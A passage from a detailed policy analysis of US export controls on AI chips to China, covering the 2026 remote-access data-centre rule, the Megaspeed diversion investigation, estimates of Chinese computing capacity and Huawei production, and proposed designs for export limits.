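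The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. But the accelerators that rank videos can also train a language model, so an official enforcing the exemption would have to know what the chips are computing, which is harder to check than the number of chips. The rules for gaming cards have the same weakness.

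The rule has a larger gap for chips that never leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports and later transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to a chip delivered from one American address to another. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would deal with remote use directly.

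### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A data centre can give Chinese companies the use of up to 757 H200s without a licence, because each H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and the limit is a total of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so about 200 of them reach the limit. That is fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip rack systems.

The threshold still allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power to repeat the best-known Chinese training run of 2024, but not to match much larger ones in a useful time. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. On 757 such chips, the same training would take about five months. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Biden administration required US developers to report, would take more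 than four years even if every chip ran at full speed. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would halve that time.

An aggregate limit is more stable than a per-chip limit as hardware improves. When Nvidia doubles the TPP of its chips, half as many fit under the aggregate limit, so the total computing power permitted stays the same. Better software still lets a customer do more with that computing power.

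Because the threshold is based on TPP, it also does not account for memory. The H20's TPP is 2,368, so 5,067 of them total about 12 million. Together they could read memory at about 20,300 terabytes per second, more than five times as fast as 757 H200s, and would be far better than those H200s at decoding text for users. Even a larger number of H20s appears to fall outside this requirement, because it covers chips in 3A090 and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below that entry. The government's April 2025 letter restricts sales of H20s to Chinese companies, but the terms Nvidia disclosed do not mention foreign operators that rent them out. This gap matters only to the extent that foreign operators buy H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

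### Staying under an aggregate limit

A limit of 12 million TPP gives data-centre operators a number to stay below, as the limit of 4,800 did for chip designers. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Operators can also adjust much more easily than chip designers. An operator can change how many chips a customer uses by editing a software setting, whereas Nvidia needed months and permanent changes to the silicon to produce the H20.

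The most obvious way around the limit would be to divide a large cluster among several buildings, each with 11 million TPP. The rule addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them operate as one, for example by sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. Two halls that work together on one training run count as one data centre under the limit, however far apart they are.

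This test works well for large training runs, because chips on the same run have to exchange results constantly. An operator that cuts the connection between two sites to keep them legally separate also makes them much less useful for training a single model.

Inference does not need such connections, and neither does generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. A company that serves a finished model can run one copy in each of ten unconnected data centres and send each user to whichever has room. A Chinese developer could rent slightly less than the limit from each of several independent operators and use it all for this kind of work. Neither the threshold nor the linking test appears to cap a customer's total across unlinked sites. The rule is therefore likely to constrain training more than inference, a weakness it shares with the 2023 limits on chips.

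It is also not entirely clear whose use counts towards the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power provided to "an entity" in one passage of its explanation and to "companies" in another. In describing the threshold, the law firm Wiley uses the singular and the law firm Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If BIS adds up all Chinese customers' use, a data centre can rent them at most 757 H200s in total, but if it counts each customer separately, ten unrelated companies could use 7,570. The first reading fits an "aggregate" limit better.

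Operators also have to decide how to count chips that customers share. Cloud companies often move capacity between customers during the day, and a Chinese company might use 1,500 H200s for half the day. Its average use would be below the limit, but its peak would be almost twice the limit. A threshold based on TPP most naturally applies to the peak, since TPP measures speed, not total computing over time.

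### Licences for five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will be diverted. The requirement applies even if no Chinese company will use the data centre and the shipment is far below 12 million TPP. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

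Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Under the other part of the rule, the American company still needs a licence to give Chinese customers more than the permitted amount.

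Ownership is a rough guide to the risk of diversion. US officials can get records more easily from an American parent company than from a recently founded foreign one, and the American company has more to lose. But an honest local operator faces the same licence requirement as a front company. BIS also threatens governments with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system if they tolerate evasion. Those governments can inspect warehouses and data centres that US agents may enter only with their cooperation.

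### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud-computing company and Nvidia partner. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

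The statement does not say that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and refers only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Megaspeed says its business was legitimate and lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning, and its investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

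The allegations of espionage are less certain. News organisations reported that US and other authorities suspected Alice Huang of spying for Beijing, which China denies. Reuters could not verify the reports. Two of its sources said the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. They also said US intelligence agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's security ministry. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

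Even without the espionage claims, the Megaspeed case shows how slowly officials can establish where chips have gone. Commerce started its inquiry in 2024, inspected the company in June 2025 and was still describing possible crimes in November 2026. The case has taken about two years and the help of a foreign police force, whereas BIS can calculate a chip's TPP from a data sheet in minutes.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

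The affair reached Nvidia's leadership because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). He soon offered to return. The board first said it did not intend to reinstate him, but did so on 23 November.

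Trump took credit for the reversal. Huamani and Madhani quote him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He also said that, according to Blanche, the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior US officials and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang. The board has also formed a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer. Three House committees arranged to interview Huang the following week.

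Within nine days of the November rule's release, the president had pressed Nvidia's board to restore its chief executive and publicly vouched for him, while the Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's former customers. This shows how close the government is to the company it regulates. None of the evidence shows that Huang knew of any diversion.

The scandal may not have caused the rule. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials could hardly have written such a detailed regulation in the three days after Huang resigned. Morrison Foerster says the rule was released amid worldwide attention to diversion and expected scrutiny from Congress. These may have affected the timing.

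### The first weeks

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries the rule names. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

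On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues relayed early press reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Nobody has published a count of the contracts or chips involved. If the reports are right, lenders and suppliers reacted well before the February deadline.

The effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the scandal. A company would normally pause shipments while it applied for newly required licences, but Nvidia also had to consider a criminal investigation into a former customer and several congressional inquiries. An operator that sells its servers to an American developer may reduce Chinese access to chips without reducing the total amount of computing, because the new owner can still use them to train or run models.

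### Objections

Operators can complain that the government changed its position quickly. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 had let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their chips "until further notice", though Holland & Knight (2026) objected that it did not define "bona fide". An operator reassured by the guidance had less than six months before the new rule required it to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Still, 90 days is more notice than Nvidia got in April 2025, when the licence requirement for the H20 took effect immediately.

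Another objection is that an operator may not be able to tell who is using its chips. The rule counts indirect access, so a data centre that rents to a software company may have to find out whether that company resells the capacity to a Chinese developer. Large cloud companies can ask for ownership records and watch for unusual use, but small ones have fewer staff and less power to demand answers. A strict reading of "indirect" would leave much of the enforcement to businesses that have no direct dealings with the final user.

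There is also a case for leaving some renting alone. A Chinese company that rents American chips pays an American or allied supplier, keeps writing software for Nvidia's products, and can lose access at any time, whereas a company that owns the chips keeps them even if relations worsen. If the United States wants Chinese developers to stay dependent on its technology, renting them chips seems better than selling them H200s. The weakness of this argument is that a customer who trains a model and downloads its weights still has them after its account is cut off.

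Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing operators need their licences, so many will have to apply before they know whether the threshold or the method will change. The comments go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so the officials who receive the objections may not be the ones who decide whether to act on them.

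## How much computing power reached China

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that by the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about as much computing power as 2.8 million H100s. About a sixth came from foreign chips they had bought legally, almost a third from Chinese-designed chips, slightly more than a third from chips rented abroad, and the rest from diverted chips. The estimate's 90% range is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because nobody has good records of the rented and diverted chips.

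These totals are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, calculates them in its *AI Chip Owners* database by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory and is based on data-sheet speeds.

### Adding up the channels

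| Channel, through about the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk's median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chip makers' sales |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Known cases, scaled up |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and production estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data centres, scaled up |

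The figure for lawful purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, and 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the next year. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 restriction. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a similar figure of 1.46 million H20s, well above the 1 million IFP had assumed in April. AMD's share is small and probably overstated. ChinaTalk treats 32,500 MI308Xs as equivalent to 21,500 H100s, which would give each MI308X a TPP of about 10,500, and AMD could not have sold a chip that fast in China without a licence.

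The choice of unit matters most for the H20. All 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's lawful sales of this cut-down chip were probably China's largest single source of computing power for decoding.

To estimate how many chips China rents, ChinaTalk started with the clusters that reporters and researchers had identified, such as ByteDance and Oracle's in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead estimates an upper limit: about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That limit is too high to narrow the range much. Distance is only a small obstacle to training on rented chips, and ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud, according to Patel, Kourabi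 and colleagues' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). ChinaTalk, however, doubts that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays on the connection to China. The remote access rule of November 2026 came too late to affect these figures.

Two checks support the rough size of the total. Another ChinaTalk writer also got about 2.8 million by estimating the computing needed to train and run China's models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That China figure is close to ChinaTalk's total without the rented chips, which is about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

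### How researchers estimate diversion

There are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, so researchers usually start with known cases and estimate how many they are missing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up for undetected smuggling, and gets a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number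 of chips each one handles, and gets 700,000. Both depend on very uncertain inputs. For example, a seller might handle anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

The detection rate has a particularly large effect on the estimate. If investigators detect 25% of smuggled chips, 100,000 known chips imply a total of 400,000. The total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

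Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the known computing power. In the first, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China. In the second, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, though its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

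The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are broadly similar, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI based its grey-market calculation on the CNAS method. A single new case can also change the result, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment. Counting only documented chips avoids guessing at a detection rate, but the count will almost certainly be too low. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, acknowledges this about its own search through six months of government records.

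Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when investigators haven't caught anyone. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls, so importers in China have less reason than exporters to hide them from customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

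Nanos and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, point to a much larger mismatch. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers, so they looked at prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. They estimate that public trade statistics show at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

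Lawful trade could account for part of the mismatch. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to send licensed H200s through the United States, so these shipments also widen the gap between the two countries' figures. A server's price can suggest what kind it is, but not whether the exporter had a licence.

SemiAnalysis also claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the 1.25 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The public trade figures can account for only part of this. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each contained eight B300s and drew 15.1 kilowatts, the maximum that IFP lists, they would need about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the claim must depend on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources,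 which outsiders can't check. The 1.5-gigawatt figure falls in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, although it also covers most of 2026.

### Beijing's limits on American chips

Licensed H200s added little to China's computing power in 2026, largely because the Chinese government kept most of them out. It had begun to discourage purchases in 2025, soon after the United States said it would allow H20 sales again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By December, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D.

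The H200 got a similar reception. According to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, Chinese customs officers reportedly received orders to block the chip a day after the US rule made sales possible in January 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had US licences, but that deliveries were still negligible and both governments were scrutinising the trade.

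ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing was granting case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. (Licence records published in November list 150,000 for Tencent.) The permitted location was Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

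Reuters reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which is the best evidence of how many chips it delivered. At a guessed price of $24,000 to $30,000 per chip, that comes to 80,000 to 100,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

Beijing has a plausible security reason for these limits. The United States has repeatedly cut off chips that Chinese companies were using, and American lawmakers have proposed tracking exported chips. But China had allowed in about 1.5 million H20s before raising concerns, which suggests it worried more about dependence on an American supplier than about a hidden flaw in the chip.

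Beijing's support for Huawei explains more of the pattern. If ByteDance can't run Nvidia chips on the mainland, it has to buy Chinese ones, and Huawei gains revenue and an experienced customer. The same aim explains why Beijing blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, a relatively weak product that competes more directly with Chinese chips. The policy hurts Chinese AI developers, because domestic suppliers can't make enough chips for all of them.

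McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get the United States to allow sales of a better chip. The United States then offered the H200, but China blocked that too, so either it was holding out for Blackwell chips or bargaining was not its main motive. Patel and colleagues also considered bargaining possible, but predicted in September 2025 that Beijing would relent once Huawei ran out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The August deliveries fit that prediction, since Huawei's foreign stockpile was shrinking then. Beijing is probably letting in enough American chips to relieve the shortage while keeping most of the mainland market for Huawei.

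### Chinese production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. McGuire got a similar share by assuming that Huawei would make between one and two million chips. Earlier estimates varied more. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments alone at 805,000.

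Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100 from 2022. The gap is probably larger in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the earlier Ascend 910C delivered 60% of the H100's performance, although its TPP is about 80% as high. Huawei also has fewer chips to put in each data centre. Its site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, contains about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

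HBM is the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung alone shipped 7 million in the month between BIS's announcement of the memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and Huawei has to share the supply with other Chinese chip designers.

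As a result, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 will use Chinese HBM, and another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and had called slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the prompt. The chip has over three times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. A company with both chips could process prompts on the 950PRs and generate answers on the H20s.

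Other Chinese designers produce much less computing power than Huawei. ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-designed H100-equivalents to Huawei and about 70,000 to Alibaba, the next largest. McGuire reports that Cambricon, a Beijing company, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. If all of them were its best model, they would add about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

Many of these chips were designed in China but manufactured elsewhere. Patel and colleagues say Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without its stock of TSMC dies. The table's figure for Chinese chips therefore partly reflects weak enforcement of the foundry rules. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

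### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

China's goal of making its own chips predates the 2022 export controls. Mishel Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Beijing announced Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial self-sufficiency, in 2015. Critics argue that the controls pushed China to develop its own chips, and the controls could have accelerated that existing effort.

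There is some evidence that the export controls encouraged China to make its own chips. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. The timing fits the October 2022 controls, although Huawei had also lost access to TSMC in 2020 because of an earlier US restriction on the company. Demand for Huawei's AI chips has grown too, and the company expects revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips also help Huawei find and fix problems in its software, which Epoch AI thinks could speed up Huawei's progress.

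But Huawei can't turn all of this demand into chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that China's factories could make the processor dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for only about 300,000. The controls on finished chips probably increased demand for Chinese processors, while those on memory and manufacturing equipment reduced supply. So far the supply shortage has had the larger effect on output. Beijing's import limits also increase demand for Huawei's chips, and IFP expects Beijing to keep favouring domestic chips whatever the United States allows.

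### Projections of the American lead

In December 2025, IFP projected that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China if there were no American exports and no smuggling. According to the report's summary, unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The body gives two slightly different ranges, 1.3 to 4.0 times and 2.1 to 6.7 times. The second assumes that American developers make full use of the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer and the H200 lacks.

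These ratios exclude chips already installed. IFP assumed that China's own production would be 1% to 2% of America's, that the Chinese government would subsidise H200 purchases by up to $15 billion, and that chip makers would shift some capacity from Blackwell chips to H200s if supplies were short. It also assumed some smuggling of Blackwell chips in the H200 scenarios but none in the baseline, so the smaller advantage in those scenarios is not entirely due to H200 exports.

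IFP's baseline still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia and Huawei alone give a ratio of 26 to 1. The unrestricted-sales scenario did not happen, because BIS limited the number of chips and Beijing blocked most of the ones BIS approved. Nvidia would have had to send China millions of H200s to cut the US advantage to 1.2 times.

IFP estimated that BIS's January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, with about four times as much computing power as China could produce that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is much higher, and implies that a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei produces in a year. McGuire said that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Nvidia and David Sacks dispute the assumption that such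 exports would all add to China's supply, because they expect American chips to replace some of Huawei's sales.

IFP and McGuire also exaggerate how far the H200 exceeds the US limits. IFP says "almost 10x", and McGuire says the chip has nine times more processing power than the maximum permitted. Both figures fit a limit of 1,600 TPP, but that is the level where performance density begins to matter, and the H20 exceeded it while still meeting the 2023 limits. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the main limit of 4,800, and 6.6 times the 2,400 that Nvidia could reach on the same die without entering either tier of the rule.

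### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, although the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the lag averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models.

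This lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought any chip. Those developers also trained on H800s, rented chips and diverted chips, so the lag reflects controls that had gaps. In 2026 it also reflects Beijing's decision to keep out H200s that the United States had approved. Even the hardware used for a particular model can be unclear. Huawei announced that its Ascend systems would support DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of its training. But Cunningham writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage.

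Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would probably buy fewer chips than those two even without export controls. The controls may also partly explain their low revenue, since a company without enough chips can't serve as many customers. Benchmarks of the best models don't measure how well a company can serve its customers. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek ran its R1 model slowly for users to save computing power, which made the service worse without lowering the model's test scores.

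## Proposals for limits that are harder to design around or reverse

Chip makers can design around an export limit because BIS publishes an exact number, and officials can reverse a limit quickly because most limits rest on regulations, letters or statements to the press. Proposals that address one problem often worsen the other. For example, a vague standard stops designers from aiming just below it, but gives officials more room to change their minds.

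### Better measurements

The most direct fix is to limit the features that chip designers have left unchanged. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced on 30 April, keeps BIS's limits on TPP and performance density and adds limits on how fast a chip can move data. A data-centre chip would also need a licence for China if it had a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined bandwidth of at least 1,700. The memory figure matches the one that press reports attributed to the government's unpublished H20 letter, so the bill would make public a threshold that the government has kept private.

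The H20, which reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, would be far over the limit. A designer could aim just below it, with 1,399 gigabytes per second for memory and 300 for links. Such a chip would take 50 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes of weights, so it could generate at most 20 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 for the H20. Customers would notice that loss much more than the A800's slower links. But three of these chips together would read memory slightly faster than one H20, and the bill doesn't limit how much memory a chip has. It also exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres, although BIS's limits on gaming cards would still apply.

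BIS could instead limit a chip's measured performance on AI work. A laboratory would run a standard set of training and inference jobs and compare the results with those of a reference chip, such as the H100. The score would reflect the chip's arithmetic, memory, links and software, but it would depend heavily on the choice of jobs. In theory, the H20 runs at 0.15 times the H100's speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck and 1.19 times when memory is. The H20 would score 0.67 if BIS averaged the two figures and 1.19, above the H100, if it used the higher one.

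The manufacturer also controls the drivers, so it could submit a chip with slow software and release a faster version after the sale. Architectural limits are less vulnerable to this because a software update can't add hardware. Ning and Wentzlaff found that such limits could also make a permitted chip's speed much more predictable.

### A standard without a number

The AI OVERWATCH bill also covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the control list. A designer can't calculate whether a chip meets that description, so a chip 1% below a threshold could still be covered. Raimondo's warning to chip makers in December 2023 was also meant to deter them from designing chips just below the limits.

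Under a broad standard, whether a chip counts as similar to a restricted one would depend on who is judging. The H20 is similar to the H100 for decoding but not for training, so an official could defend either answer. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again in July, although the chip had not changed. A broad standard would make such reversals easier to justify.

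Companies would also try to find the limit by submitting one design after another. AMD may have learned something about the limit this way when Commerce officials reportedly told it that the MI309 was too powerful to sell without a licence. After a few such answers, the larger chip makers would know roughly where the limit was, while smaller companies and the public would not.

### Limits that move with the technology

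A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips every year. One alternative is a limit that rises on a schedule. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit speed, which is growth of about 62% a year. If the 4,800 limit had risen at that rate since October 2022, it would have passed the H100's TPP in about March 2025 and reached roughly 33,000 by October 2026. Companies could plan for such a schedule. But a forecast made in 2022 could easily be wrong by 2026, and officials would then have to choose between keeping a bad limit and making another unexpected change.

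A relative limit instead tracks actual products. For example, BIS could set it at 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's best data-centre chip, which is close to the ratio of 4,800 to the H100's TPP.

| Best chip | TPP | Limit at 30% | Effect on the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 1,498 | The V100, at 2,000, needs a licence |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 4,750 | The A100, at 4,992, still needs a licence |
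| B300 (2025) | About 60,000 | 18,000 | The H100 and H200, at 15,832, no longer need one |

Under a relative limit, the best chip always has 3.3 times the TPP of the best one that Nvidia can freely export. Under a fixed limit of 4,800, that gap grows from 3.3-fold for the H100 to 12.5-fold for the B300. A relative limit is therefore useful for preserving a lead over a rival, but it is a poor way to keep a particular capability out of reach, because the permitted TPP rises almost fourfold between the H100 and the B300.

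Nvidia could also loosen the limit on its own exports by launching a faster chip, even if it sold few of them. BIS could prevent this by basing the limit on the average TPP of all the chips American customers bought in the previous year. BIS would also have to choose a number format. The B300's TPP of 60,000 is for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 doesn't support, and the limit would be lower if BIS compared the two chips at 8 or 16 bits.

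Limits could also be set relative to China's own chips. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would order an assessment of chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, covering their processing power, memory, links, manufacturing costs and ability to run AI effectively. The amendment is meant to gather information, but BIS could use the results to set a limit. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so a limit at that level would exclude the H200, while a limit at 30% of a B300's TPP would allow it. If the limit depended on Chinese chips, Huawei could loosen US controls by exaggerating its specifications, or by announcing an excellent chip that it could make only in small quantities.

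### Caps on total computing power

A cap on total compute removes most of the benefit of designing a weaker chip, because each unit of TPP counts equally against the cap whichever chip provides it. BIS already applies this idea to individual products through its 50% volume cap, and to data centres through the 12 million TPP threshold. A national cap would extend it to all the compute that Chinese companies can use. BIS would keep a running total and stop granting licences when the total reached the cap.

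To enforce such a cap, BIS would have to know how much compute Chinese companies already have. Epoch AI's range of estimates for smuggled chips is so wide that if the cap were a million H100-equivalents, officials couldn't tell whether smuggled chips alone had already reached it.

The AI OVERWATCH bill has a looser version of a national cap. Before approving a licence, BIS would have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 14.4 million H100-equivalents went to the United States from 2022 to 2025 and about 2 million to China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. A sale of 100,000 H200s would reduce the ratio to 6.9. Because each sale narrows the lead only slightly, the test could block almost every sale or almost none, depending on how strictly BIS interprets it.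 A fixed minimum ratio would be clearer, though officials would still have to estimate both totals.

### Limits set by Congress

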